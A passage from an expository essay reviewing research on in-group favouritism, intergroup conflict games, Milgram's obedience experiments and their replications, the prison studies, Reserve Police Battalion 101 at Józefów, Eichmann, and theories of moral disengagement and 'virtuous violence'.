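|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group member gets | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Out-group member gets | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

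A boy who wanted as much as possible for his own group would choose option 5, which also gives the two recipients the highest combined total. A boy who wanted to be fair would choose option 3. Option 1 makes sense only for a boy who wants his own group to come out ahead, because the in-group member gets 12 points fewer than under option 5 but finishes 6 points ahead of the other recipient instead of 6 behind.

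The gap between the groups' payments had the clearest influence on the boys' choices, and some boys gave up money for their own side to widen it. The amount paid to the in-group also mattered, but the total paid to both recipients made no significant difference. Tajfel and Turner (1979) report in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that fairness influenced the choices too, so the boys were not simply trying to beat the other group. Michael Billig and Tajfel found the same favouritism in 1973 when they told participants that the groups were random, so the result did not depend on a supposed shared taste in art.

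*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how social psychologists portray human nature, objects that the experiment removes the usual reasons for dividing money, such as merit, need or past favours. Participants have little to go on except the group labels, and they may guess that the experimenter expects them to use the labels. Tajfel and Turner had answered an earlier version of this objection by reporting that few participants guessed the hypothesis and that not all of those who did acted on it. They also asked why such a faint hint should produce competition so much more easily than fairness or cooperation.

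Their answer defends the finding, but it doesn't show that minimal groups reveal much about everyday prejudice. In *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes in minority and majority race children*, Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025) found the usual favouritism in their sample as a whole, but a child's bias towards a made-up group was unrelated to the child's preference for a racial group.

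### Pride or expected favours?

Tajfel and Turner explained the results with what became social identity theory. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. They judge a group by comparing it with others, so putting their own group ahead improves their self-image. On this view, the boys valued the money mainly as a way to compare the groups, which is why they would give some up to widen the gap. In a later experiment, children discriminated more against groups whose performance they could compare with their own, even though they had no more money to gain by it.

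Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, suspected that participants were trading favours. Each boy knew that others were dividing money too, and might have favoured his own group because he expected its members to favour him in return. Yamagishi and his colleagues tested this by telling participants that they would receive a fixed sum whatever anyone else decided. The participants then stopped favouring their own group.

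This is strong evidence that expected favours matter, but they don't easily explain option 1. A boy who hopes his group will treat him well should want its members to hand out 19 points rather than 7. Social identity theory more naturally predicts that he would sacrifice the extra points.

Both explanations assume that the groups matter. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) removed the groups in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*. In seven experiments with more than 1,400 people, each participant chose a painting, estimated a number of dots or tossed a coin, then assigned money to one other person. Participants knew only that person's corresponding choice or coin toss, according to Open Forum's *Heads or tails we hate you*. Participants gave an average of 43.1 per cent more to someone whose result matched their own.

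Billig and Tajfel found that a random group label produced more discrimination than similarity between individuals did. This is compatible with Deschrijver and Ramsey's findings if any difference between two people leads to some discrimination and a group label adds more. Two people who both throw heads may also briefly feel like a group, in which case Deschrijver and Ramsey did not fully remove group identity.

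### How strong is the preference?

In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 experiments on cooperation within and between groups. They found a small to medium level of favouritism, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the amount that people typically vary) of 0.32. If gifts follow a bell curve, the average gift to an in-group member is larger than about 63 per cent of gifts to out-group members, compared with 50 per cent if there were no favouritism. Players favoured their group more when their earnings depended on each other, as Yamagishi's account predicts.

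*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether 18,411 people favored their own nation. Each player had 10 units of money and could keep them or give some or all to a partner, who received double. The partner had the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player ends up with 20 units if both give everything and 10 if both keep everything, but a player always earns more by keeping, whatever the partner does.

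Each participant made 12 such decisions with different partners, some from the same nation, some from another and some of unknown nationality. People gave about four of their 10 units on average, and roughly 0.3 of a unit more to compatriots than to the others. This preference had a Cohen's *d* of 0.22 and was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations. Most participants played for imaginary money, but people in Brazil, India and Poland who played for real money behaved much the same.

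The experiment also tested whether people favour compatriots to protect their reputation. Participants knew that the researchers would publish half of their decisions online under a pseudonym and keep the other half private. They gave slightly more when the decision was public, but favoured compatriots just as much in private. This counts against the reputation part of Yamagishi's account, though a pseudonym offers little reputation to protect. The results gave more support to the part about expectations, since people expected more from compatriots and those expectations were associated with the favouritism.

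If people favour their own group because they expect more from its members, group membership should matter less once they know how a partner behaves. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis of games in which people deal with the same partner many times, found that people paid most attention to what the partner did, and found no effect of group membership on how they learned whom to trust.

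Nearly minimal groups can produce a larger effect than nationality did. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) gave 1,850 people repeated choices between a selfish option and a generous one. The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other person was in the same group. Someone who was generous to outsiders 20 per cent of the time would therefore be generous to their own group about 53 per cent of the time. The groups were not strictly minimal because participants had first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus.

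Favouritism appeared in every country but varied in size. It was stronger where governments were less effective, which Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup attribute to people relying on close allies when institutions are unreliable. Romano and colleagues had found no such link. In the 20-country experiment, people with generous dispositions also treated the two groups more differently than selfish people did, since selfish people give little to anyone.

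### Helping without harming

None of these results establishes hostility. In 1999, the psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued that loyalty comes first and doesn't need an enemy. People depend on their group to survive, and trusting its members more than strangers lets them cooperate without checking everyone's record. This requires them to care less about outsiders, but not to hate them. Brewer drew on a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa she had carried out with Donald Campbell. Almost every group rated itself above its neighbours for qualities such as honesty, but the groups that thought most highly of themselves did not keep a greater distance from outsiders.

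Brewer thought favouritism could do harm. An employer who gives every job to people from his own town shuts out everyone else, whether or not he dislikes them.

Romano and colleagues likewise concluded that their participants wanted to favour compatriots rather than harm foreigners. However, they noted that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of the wish to harm, because players can refuse to give but can't take anything away.

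In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game that allows both. Two groups of three people play, and each player has 10 tokens. A player can do three things with a token:

- Keep it and earn 2 units of money.
- Put it in the within-group pool, which pays 1 unit to each of the three members of the player's own group.
- Put it in the between-group pool, which also pays 1 unit to each member of the player's own group, but takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

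The table gives the effect of one player's choice for all 10 tokens:

| Choice | The player | Each teammate | Each member of the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-group pool | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Between-group pool | +10 | +10 | −10 |

A selfish player keeps the tokens, while a loyal player can use either pool to give up 10 units so that two teammates gain 20 between them. The only reasons to choose the between-group pool over the within-group pool are to hurt the other group or to get further ahead of it. This choice costs the player nothing extra, but if all six players make it, each earns nothing, whereas each would earn 30 units if all six chose the within-group pool.

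Players who contributed chose the within-group pool almost exclusively. Letting group members talk before the game made them help each other more, but did not make them more aggressive towards the other group.

Tajfel's boys had paid to widen the gap between groups, but Halevy's players would not widen it even for free. One likely reason is that the boys could widen it by giving an outsider less, while Halevy's players had to take money from someone. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, tested this difference with football fans and supporters of political parties. They used Halevy's game and a variant that made players choose between helping only their own group and helping both. Even rivals were generally reluctant to harm each other, except when the groups were divided over morality. Greater enmity led people to refuse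 to help the other group, but not to attack it.

Generous people seem especially sensitive to whether favouring their own group harms another. In other experiments, participants with generous dispositions favoured their own group as long as this did not hurt the other one, while selfish participants favoured it even when it did.

The game also suggests how loyalty can lead to harm without hatred. In an older version, players had only the between-group pool, so anyone who wanted to help their group had to hurt the other one. When groups played repeatedly, adding the harmless option significantly reduced the conflict, even though half of the groups had first been through a period of heightened hostility. Soldiers are usually in a position closer to the older version. They often can't protect their comrades without shooting at the other side, so an observer who sees only the shooting can't tell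 whether it comes from loyalty or hatred.

### Scarcity, threat and attack

Before Tajfel, the leading explanation of hostility between groups was that they competed for things both wanted. Muzafer Sherif tested this at summer camps by splitting up boys who had become friends and putting them on opposing teams in contests only one side could win. Tajfel and Turner note how easily this ended the friendships, much as companions at Ngogo became enemies after the community split. But the organisers set up the contests, so the camps are weaker evidence of how often boys would start such a conflict themselves.

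Even mild scarcity changes how people share. In *Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited*, children in Singapore handed out toys to a member of their own minimal group and a member of another. With two toys, most gave one to each. When there was a third toy, they tended to give it to the child in their own group. *Ingroup favoritism overrides fairness when resources are limited* reports a similar shift when there was not enough to serve both groups equally. Scarcity made sharing less fair in these experiments, but unfair sharing is much less serious than violence.

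Beliefs about who is in need can affect giving more than group identity does. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025) studied Afrocolombian and Emberá residents of two mixed communities in Colombia. Favouritism toward one's own ethnic group varied between residents and between the two communities. This favouritism seemed to come from different beliefs about which group was poorer rather than from ethnic identity itself. Giving to one's own group may therefore be an attempt to help the people who seem to need it most.

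Threat has a stronger effect. In 2016, Ori Weisel and Ro'i Zultan found that people contributed more to a conflict when they saw the danger as aimed at their group, and less when they saw it as aimed at them personally. Their behaviour depended on whether the other side could hurt them, regardless of whether they could hurt the other side. In the same year, Robert Böhm, Hannes Rusch and Özgür Gürerk reported that the wish to defend their group led people to harm another group, both in retaliation and pre-emptively. A leader who wants a war therefore has good reason to describe it as self-defence.

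In another 2016 study, De Dreu and his colleagues used a game that separates attack from defence. Three attackers face three defenders, and each player decides how much of a starting sum to spend on fighting. Players never get back what they spend. If the attackers spend more in total than the defenders, they take everything the defenders have left. Otherwise, both sides keep what they have not spent.

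Suppose each player starts with 20 units. If the attackers spend 5 each and the defenders spend 4 each, the attack succeeds by 15 to 12. The attackers split the defenders' remaining 48 units, and each finishes with 31. If the defenders also spend 5 each, the attack fails and each of the six players is left with 15, instead of the 20 they would have kept if nobody had spent anything.

Across 92 contests, defenders contributed more and coordinated better than attackers, and survived about 70 per cent of attacks. Their incentives could explain this even if people don't love their group more when they defend it, because defenders who lose are left with nothing, while an attacker who stays out of the fight keeps the full 20 units. The attackers stood to gain money, so they didn't need to hate anyone to attack.

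Much of the attackers' difficulty was in coordinating, because an attacker who spent 5 units wasted them if the other two spent too little. When group members decided in turn instead of simultaneously, later players could see what earlier ones had contributed, and the attackers' success rate doubled. A commander who can order everyone to advance removes even more of the uncertainty about what others will do.

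## Why do ordinary people carry out orders to harm?

In laboratory experiments, many people will hurt a stranger because an experimenter tells them to continue. They do it most readily when the experimenter is in the room, the victim is out of sight and nobody else refuses. Psychologists still disagree about whether this is obedience, because participants tended to stop when the experimenter's words sounded like an order. The experiments also explain only part of what happened in the Holocaust, where some of the killers had a chance to refuse but did not.

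### Milgram's experiment

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran his experiments between August 1961 and May 1962. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes a version with 40 men aged 20 to 50 who had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. They included postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. Each was paid $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened. A session went as follows:

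1. The volunteer meets a second man, an accountant who is secretly working for Milgram. They draw slips of paper to decide who will be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the volunteer always gets that role.
2. The experimenter, in a grey technician's coat, straps the learner into a chair in the next room and attaches an electrode to his wrist. He says that the shocks can be extremely painful but cause no permanent damage.
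3. The teacher receives a real shock of 45 volts as a sample. He then sits at a machine with 30 switches, which run from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels start at "Slight Shock" and reach "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches are marked only "XXX".
4. The teacher tests the learner's memory for pairs of words. He gives a shock for every wrong answer and moves up one switch each time. The learner, who feels nothing, gets about three answers in four wrong.
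5. At 300 volts the learner pounds on the wall and stops answering. The experimenter tells the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounds again at 315 volts, and after that he makes no sound.
6. When the teacher hesitates, the experimenter uses up to four prods in a fixed order. He first asks the teacher to carry on, then tells him that the experiment requires it, then that it is essential, and finally that he has "no other choice". If the teacher still refuses after the fourth, the session ends.

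Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected about 1 per cent of people to reach 450 volts. Of the 40 men, 26 (65 per cent) did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and nine of the 14 who refused to continue stopped soon after the pounding began.

Many of the men sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen laughed nervously, and one laughed so violently that the experimenter had to stop the session. Yet the experimenter had no way to punish anyone for leaving.

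### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. In most of them the learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150 and screamed at 285. The table gives the results of nine versions.

| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch, and the participant only reads out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Learner pounds on the wall but doesn't cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
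| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached only by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chooses the level of every shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

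The last row is good evidence that participants were not looking for an excuse to be cruel. When they could choose the shock level, they gave an average of less than 60 volts, which was too weak to make the learner complain. The first row is closer to how large organisations work, since most people who contribute to mass harm do a supporting job and leave the violence to someone else.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6 per cent) went to 450 volts, which is lower than the famous 65 per cent. The figure depends on which versions Milgram chose to run, so it isn't an estimate of how obedient people are in general. If he had run more with rebellious colleagues, it would be lower.

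Comparing the versions is more informative. When someone told participants to raise the shocks, 49 per cent reached the maximum, compared with 12 per cent when nobody did. Pressure from peers did not have the same effect. In one version, two people posing as fellow volunteers kept proposing stronger shocks, but the participant could keep the level down, and only 7 of 40 let it reach 450 volts.

The prestige of Yale mattered less in Milgram's obedience experiment than textbooks suggest. When he repeated it in a dingy office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, 19 of 40 participants gave the maximum shock. Authors usually compare this with the 25 of 40 in a Yale version where the learner didn't mention a heart condition. The Bridgeport learner mentioned one at the start, and in the two Yale versions with that script, 26 and 20 of 40 participants gave the maximum shock, the second only one more than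 in Bridgeport.

### Would people still do it?

Few ethics committees would now allow the full experiment, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped it at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Of Milgram's participants who went past this point, 79 per cent had continued to 450 volts, the maximum. In Burger's main version, 70 per cent were ready to go on past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's. If 79 per cent of those had continued to the maximum, about 55 per cent of Burger's participants would have reached it, compared with 65 per cent of Milgram's.

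That estimate assumes that people today would behave past 150 volts as Milgram's participants did, which nobody has tested. Burger also screened out people who might find the experience too distressing, and told the rest several times that they could leave and keep their money. These reminders should have made refusal easier, yet his result was similar to Milgram's.

One of Burger's results differed from Milgram's. In Milgram's study, obedience fell to 10 per cent when participants saw two other people refuse. In Burger's, participants who first watched one person refuse were as likely to continue as those who hadn't, so a single dissenter may not be enough to reduce obedience.

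Researchers elsewhere have also found high compliance. Uzelac and Yang's *Obedience to Authority* describes a 2015 Polish study that followed Burger's milder procedure. In that study, 90 per cent of participants did everything the experimenter asked. More recently, researchers have adapted the experiment to language models.

### Handing over responsibility

Milgram's own explanation was that people acting under authority stop feeling responsible for what they do. In this agentic state, as he called it, a person sees himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes. In *The Perils of Obedience* (1973), Milgram stresses that such a person still has a conscience, but now judges himself by how well he does his job. One participant, a welder, forced the learner's hand onto the shock plate until the shocks reached 450 volts, then told the experimenter he was honoured to have helped.

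Two other cases show how much responsibility mattered. An unemployed man whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi protested at 180 volts that he was not going to kill the learner. He asked who would take responsibility if anything happened, the experimenter said that he would, and Prozi went on. At 375 volts, afraid that the learner was hurt or worse, he asked again, got the same answer, and continued to the end. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, refused to go beyond 210 volts. She said that she did not want to be responsible for any harm, and no assurance from the experimenter changed her mind.

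Burger and two colleagues later found the same pattern in recordings of his participants. *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that those who said they felt responsible for their actions were the least likely to go past 150 volts. Those who voiced concern for the learner needed more prods but were just as likely to continue.

Milgram's theory of the agentic state, in which people feel like mere instruments of an authority, explains why nearly everyone continued when another person pressed the switch. It explains less well how participants treated the learner. In a later virtual-reality version, people tried to help him by stressing the correct answer as they read out the choices, which someone in that state would have no reason to do. Milgram had seen similar gestures, such as very brief shocks, and thought they let people ease their conscience without defying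 the experimenter. His theory can fit these cases, but it then does little to predict who will obey, unless we infer the agentic state from the obedience it is supposed to explain.

### Believing in the experiment

Social psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who led the pooled analysis) and Stephen Reicher think that participants continued because they believed in the research. In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) describe participants as torn between the learner and the experimenter. Participants follow the experimenter if they identify more with him and the science he represents than with the learner. On this view, called engaged followership, people carry out harmful orders because they identify with the authority's cause.

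In Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter used four scripted prods when participants hesitated to give shocks. The second appealed to the needs of the experiment, while the fourth was plainly an order. If people had a strong tendency to obey orders, the fourth should have worked best, but in Burger's partial replication, every participant who heard it refused to continue.

This comparison is flawed because the experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had already resisted the first three. They were the most reluctant participants and might have refused whatever he said next. *Nothing by mere authority*, a 2014 study by Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney, avoided this problem by giving each group of participants a different prod. Participants had to apply negative words to increasingly pleasant groups of people. They were more likely to continue the more their prod appealed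 to science, and less likely the more it resembled an order. This is better evidence about the effect of wording, but choosing an unkind word is much milder than giving an electric shock.

In one study, the researchers also tried to measure identification by asking psychologists and students to judge how strongly participants in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would have identified with each side. These judgements correlated with the actual rates of obedience. But judges who expect people to feel closer to a learner in the same room may also expect them to disobey, so the correlation doesn't show that identification caused the differences in obedience.

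In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) came closer to Milgram's original experiments by restaging several versions with professional actors immersed in a character. Actors who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. But there were only 14 actors, and they described their loyalties afterwards, so those who had given the maximum shock may have justified it by deciding that the research was important.

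An experiment can avoid that problem by varying how scientific the task seems before participants begin. Birney (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, reports that participants completed more of an unpleasant online task when they thought it served neuroscience rather than social science. This happened in two studies but not in a third, perhaps because the third took place in late 2020, when the pandemic had raised the standing of social science.

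Engaged followership explains the effect of the prods better than Milgram's theory does. It also explains why some participants were grateful. After Milgram told them the truth and praised their contribution to science, one wrote that he was happy to have been of service and urged Milgram to continue. The lower obedience in Bridgeport is weaker evidence. Haslam and Reicher take it as a sign that people identified less with a less prestigious institution, but the pooled analysis found no reliable effect of the setting. Belief in science also doesn't easily explain why people were so much more willing to read out words than to press the switch, since both jobs served the same experiment.

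### Doubting the shocks

The Australian writer Gina Perry offers the less alarming explanation that many of Milgram's participants suspected the shocks were fake. She searched Milgram's archive, and in *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012) she describes participants who noticed details that didn't fit. She also describes an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata, who found that in most versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones than those who had doubts.

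Milgram wrote in 1963 that no participant suspected the machine was a fake. But in his later questionnaire, about 56 per cent said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24 per cent said they had some doubts but thought he probably was.

In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, the psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris reply that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real. They also ask why people would be so upset if they knew nobody was being hurt.

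Whether obedient and defiant participants were similarly convinced that the shocks were real depends on where one draws the line. In the figures Milgram published in 1974, 48 per cent of those who obeyed said they had fully believed it, compared with 62.5 per cent of those who refused. Including people who thought the shocks were probably real raises the figures to 74 and 85 per cent. We can calculate from these answers that about 37 per cent of the full believers went to 450 volts, compared with about 52 per cent of everyone else. Doubt may therefore have raised the rate of obedience, but a large minority of those who said they had no doubts still obeyed.

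Even these figures rely on what participants said afterwards. Those who obeyed could excuse themselves by claiming to have seen through the trick, while others who had seen through it might not have admitted it for fear of disappointing Milgram. Participants who had doubts but thought the shocks might be real still didn't have much of an excuse for pressing the switch.

Perry's explanation helps account for the lower obedience when the learner was nearby, if his suffering was more convincing up close. But participants who knew it was all a pretence would have had little reason to stop when the experimenter left the room.

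The pooled analysis, which Perry also helped to write, raises a separate problem. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods to keep people going, and some of the participants whom Milgram counted as obedient may have tried to refuse more than four times. *Manufacturing Pessimism* adds that Milgram had adjusted the procedure beforehand to produce high compliance. His results still help to show what makes people more or less likely to continue, but the 65 per cent figure reflects considerable effort to get participants to do so.

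The explanations are compatible, since one person could value the research, let the experimenter take the blame and half suspect a trick. The small increases in voltage may also have mattered, because someone who has just given 285 volts needs a reason to think that 300 is different. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists, among other explanations, people's tendency to continue an activity once they have begun.

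### Two mock prisons

Philip Zimbardo made a stronger claim than Milgram's. In 1971 he turned part of Stanford's psychology department into a mock prison and randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners. Some guards treated the prisoners so badly that he ended the study after six days. He concluded that the guards had needed no orders, because abuse was a natural consequence of wearing a guard's uniform and having power over others.

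The guards had received more guidance than this suggests. In a briefing before the study began, Zimbardo told them that they could create fear and boredom in the prisoners and would be taking away their individuality. In 2019, the French researcher Thibault Le Texier described more evidence from Stanford's archive, including a recording in which the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. The study therefore can't show that a role makes people cruel without encouragement from the people in charge. Some guards didn't become brutal despite this encouragement, while the worst ones invented humiliations of their own.

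Haslam and Reicher ran a similar prison study with the BBC, without telling the guards how to behave. The guards never came together as a group, but the prisoners did, and they successfully challenged the guards' authority and set up a more equal system. When that system began to fail, some participants planned a much harsher hierarchy. Haslam and Reicher conclude that people act out a role only when they identify with the group it belongs to. Their participants knew they were being filmed for television, which may have restrained the guards, but that possibility is not evidence that being given a role is enough to make people harm others.

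### The policemen at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 is the best-known case in which ordinary men had an explicit chance not to kill. It had just under 500 men, mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. On the morning of 13 July 1942, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered them outside the Polish village of Józefów. Visibly upset, he told them to round up the village's Jews, send the men fit for work to a camp, and shoot the women, children and elderly. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

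One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp cut the captain short, and ten or so others followed. About a dozen men, roughly 2 per cent of the battalion, took up the offer. The rest carried out the orders, and by evening they had killed about 1,500 people. Some of them dropped out during the day by asking for a different job, hiding or deliberately missing. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot avoided it or stopped. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

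Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) relies mainly on statements that 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101 gave to West German investigators in the 1960s. Browning explains their participation in the killings mainly by conformity. The men had only moments to decide, and anyone who stepped out left an unpleasant job to his comrades, on whom he depended in an occupied country. Those who refused usually said they were too weak to kill. Few said that the killing was wrong, which would have been a criticism of everyone who stayed. Fear of punishment is a poor explanation, because Browning found no documented case of a German being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

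Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed because they thought it was right. In his view, antisemitism in German culture had long included the belief that the Jews should be eliminated. He cites cruelty that no order required, men who volunteered for later shootings, and photographs the men took as souvenirs. He also argues that those who stayed did so willingly, since they had been offered the chance to step out.

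Browning and Goldhagen disagree partly about how far to trust the former policemen's statements. Under West German law, racial hatred could turn a killing into murder, so the men had good reason to hide any antisemitism. Goldhagen therefore discounts statements in which they excuse themselves. Browning agrees that they had reason to lie, but thinks that rejecting all such statements leaves mainly evidence that supports Goldhagen. He also points out that the battalion included a small group from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Germany and apparently behaved much like the others.

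Browning's account better explains why upset and reluctant men went on shooting. But conformity only explains why a man did what his comrades were doing, not why they were killing Jews or why men felt ashamed of refusing rather than of shooting. Years of Nazi propaganda and a war against supposed enemies of Germany help explain that. Browning does not deny that antisemitic beliefs mattered, so the dispute is mostly about whether the men needed to hate Jews intensely to kill them, or only to care less about them than about their own standing in the battalion.

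The early refusals at Józefów resemble Milgram's version with the rebellious teachers in that others followed after Trapp protected the first man to refuse. But two of the three teachers in Milgram's version were rebels, while the early refusers at Józefów were only a dozen of nearly 500 men, so a man who looked around saw almost everyone staying in line.

### Eichmann at his desk and in Argentina

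Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of millions of Jews to their deaths. The philosopher Hannah Arendt attended his trial in Jerusalem in 1961 and was struck by how ordinary he seemed. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she wrote of the "banality of evil" and described him as a man who spoke in clichés, wanted to advance his career, and failed to think about what his work meant for its victims. Milgram thought his experiments supported her, since his participants also did harm from a sense of duty and without any special hostility.

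At his trial, Eichmann had every reason to present himself as a minor official who followed orders. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, first published in German in 2011, the German philosopher Bettina Stangneth examined what he had said before his capture. She drew on his notes and on interviews he gave in Argentina in 1957 to Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Among sympathisers, Eichmann boasted about his work and called himself a committed fighter for his people. He regretted only that the Nazis had not killed more Jews.

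His conduct during the war fits these statements. Haslam and Reicher note that he had to work out many practical details of the deportations himself, and that he resisted his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when he thought Himmler was not being ruthless enough. An official who only wanted to obey would not have done this.

Arendt had seen only part of the Argentine material. Stangneth's evidence refutes the popular picture of Eichmann as a clerk without convictions, and Arendt was wrong to the extent that she accepted his performance in court. The evidence counts less against her broader idea that someone can organise mass murder without being a sadist or mentally ill. A committed Nazi could still speak in clichés and never consider his victims' point of view.

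### From the laboratory to genocide

Milgram acknowledged in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority* that his laboratory was enormously different from Nazi Germany. He thought the differences might be relatively unimportant if the essence of obedience was the same in both. But some of them affect the obedience he was trying to explain. The experimenter told participants that the shocks would do no lasting damage, whereas the policemen at Józefów knew they were killing people. Participants also had no time to reflect during a session of about an hour, while the battalion killed for more than a year, long enough for men to think about it, get used to it or ask for a transfer.

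Milgram's results would also lead us to expect more refusals than there were at Józefów. When participants had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate, 70 per cent stopped before the end, although the experimenter kept telling them to go on. Trapp's men stood within arm's reach of their victims and had permission to leave, yet at least 80 per cent of those assigned to shoot continued. Something besides obedience must explain the difference. Plausible explanations include loyalty to comrades, hatred of Jews, the war itself and the moral reasons that killers give themselves.

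The experiments still show that people can do serious harm without hating the victim, and that the same kind of person may refuse in one situation and comply in another. This gives us reason to doubt that everyone who kept lists or drove trains was a fanatic. We learn much less from them about the people who planned the killing, because Milgram's participants only had to press the next switch, not find the victims, schedule the trains or persuade others to help.

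## How do people who think themselves good take part in mass harm?

There are two opposed accounts of how people can do serious harm and still think of themselves as good. The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura argued that they switch off the self-condemnation they would normally feel. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most violent people would not condemn themselves in the first place, because they believe the violence is morally required. Experiments suggest that each account may be right about different participants. But neither predicts how many people will take part, because that also depends on how organisers divide the work and on what each person sees the others do.

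### Switching off self-condemnation

Bandura called his account moral disengagement. In his view, people usually avoid breaking their own moral standards because they would condemn themselves afterwards, but this self-condemnation works only when something activates it. He identified eight ways in which people keep it inactive. Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* applies all eight to the American death penalty:

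| Mechanism | What people do | In executions |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Present the harm as serving a good purpose | Killing a murderer obeys the Bible or protects the public |
| Euphemistic language | Give the harm a milder name | People speak of "capital punishment" or a legal penalty |
| Advantageous comparison | Set the harm beside something worse | An execution looks merciful next to the prisoner's own crimes |
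| Displacement of responsibility | Attribute the decision to an authority | A guard says that the decision belongs to judges and juries |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Share the act among many people | Each officer straps down one part of the prisoner's body |
| Minimising the consequences | Play down or dispute the suffering | Staff play down what the prisoner feels |
| Dehumanisation | Regard the victim as less than human | Staff attribute subhuman qualities to the prisoner |
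| Blaming the victim | Hold the victim responsible for the harm | The prisoner brought the execution on himself |

The execution procedure encourages some of this thinking. A San Quentin guard who had strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in 126 executions said, "I wasn't the executioner."

*The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of prison staff in three Southern states. It drew on interviews with nearly 250 people, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Execution teams used moral justification, denial of responsibility and dehumanisation more than the other two groups did. Support teams, who comfort the prisoner and the victims' families, rejected such thinking even more firmly than guards who had no part in executions.

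Bandura would expect this pattern, but it doesn't show that the work caused the attitudes, because people who already favour the death penalty may be more willing to join an execution team. The support teams are a better clue, since their members became more morally disengaged as they took part in more executions. Bandura attributes this to hearing the victims' families describe the murders. But someone who hears these descriptions may be making a moral judgement that the murderer deserves to die, rather than avoiding one.

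Moral justification, which Bandura considers especially influential, raises the same problem. One member of an execution team said that he would stop if the work went against his morals and the Bible. If he meant it, he was still following his conscience and believed the work was right. Bandura accepts that a moral purpose can lead people to support killing as a matter of conscience while also stopping them from condemning themselves for it. People disagree about whether executions are just, so an executioner who feels no guilt may have suppressed his conscience or may have no reason to feel guilty.

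### Violence as a duty

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), Fiske and Rai develop the second possibility, arguing that people mostly use violence to shape their relationships as they think right. A father who beats a disobedient son is enforcing his authority, a man who avenges a killing is getting even, and a man who kills his sister over the family's honour believes he is keeping the family pure. Fiske and Rai call such acts moral only in the sense that the people who commit them feel they are right or even obligatory.

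*Honor in the Wild* gives the example of blood revenge in the mountain villages of Montenegro, studied by Boehm, the anthropologist who also collected the accounts of foragers executing bullies. The villagers did not think killing for revenge broke any moral rule, and a man who failed to take revenge could not keep a decent social standing. A stronger conscience might lead to more killing in such a village.

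This account explains some cruelty better than Bandura's does. Killers often humiliate their victims, put them on trial or tell them why they are suffering. Someone who had merely stopped caring about the victims would have no reason to do this.

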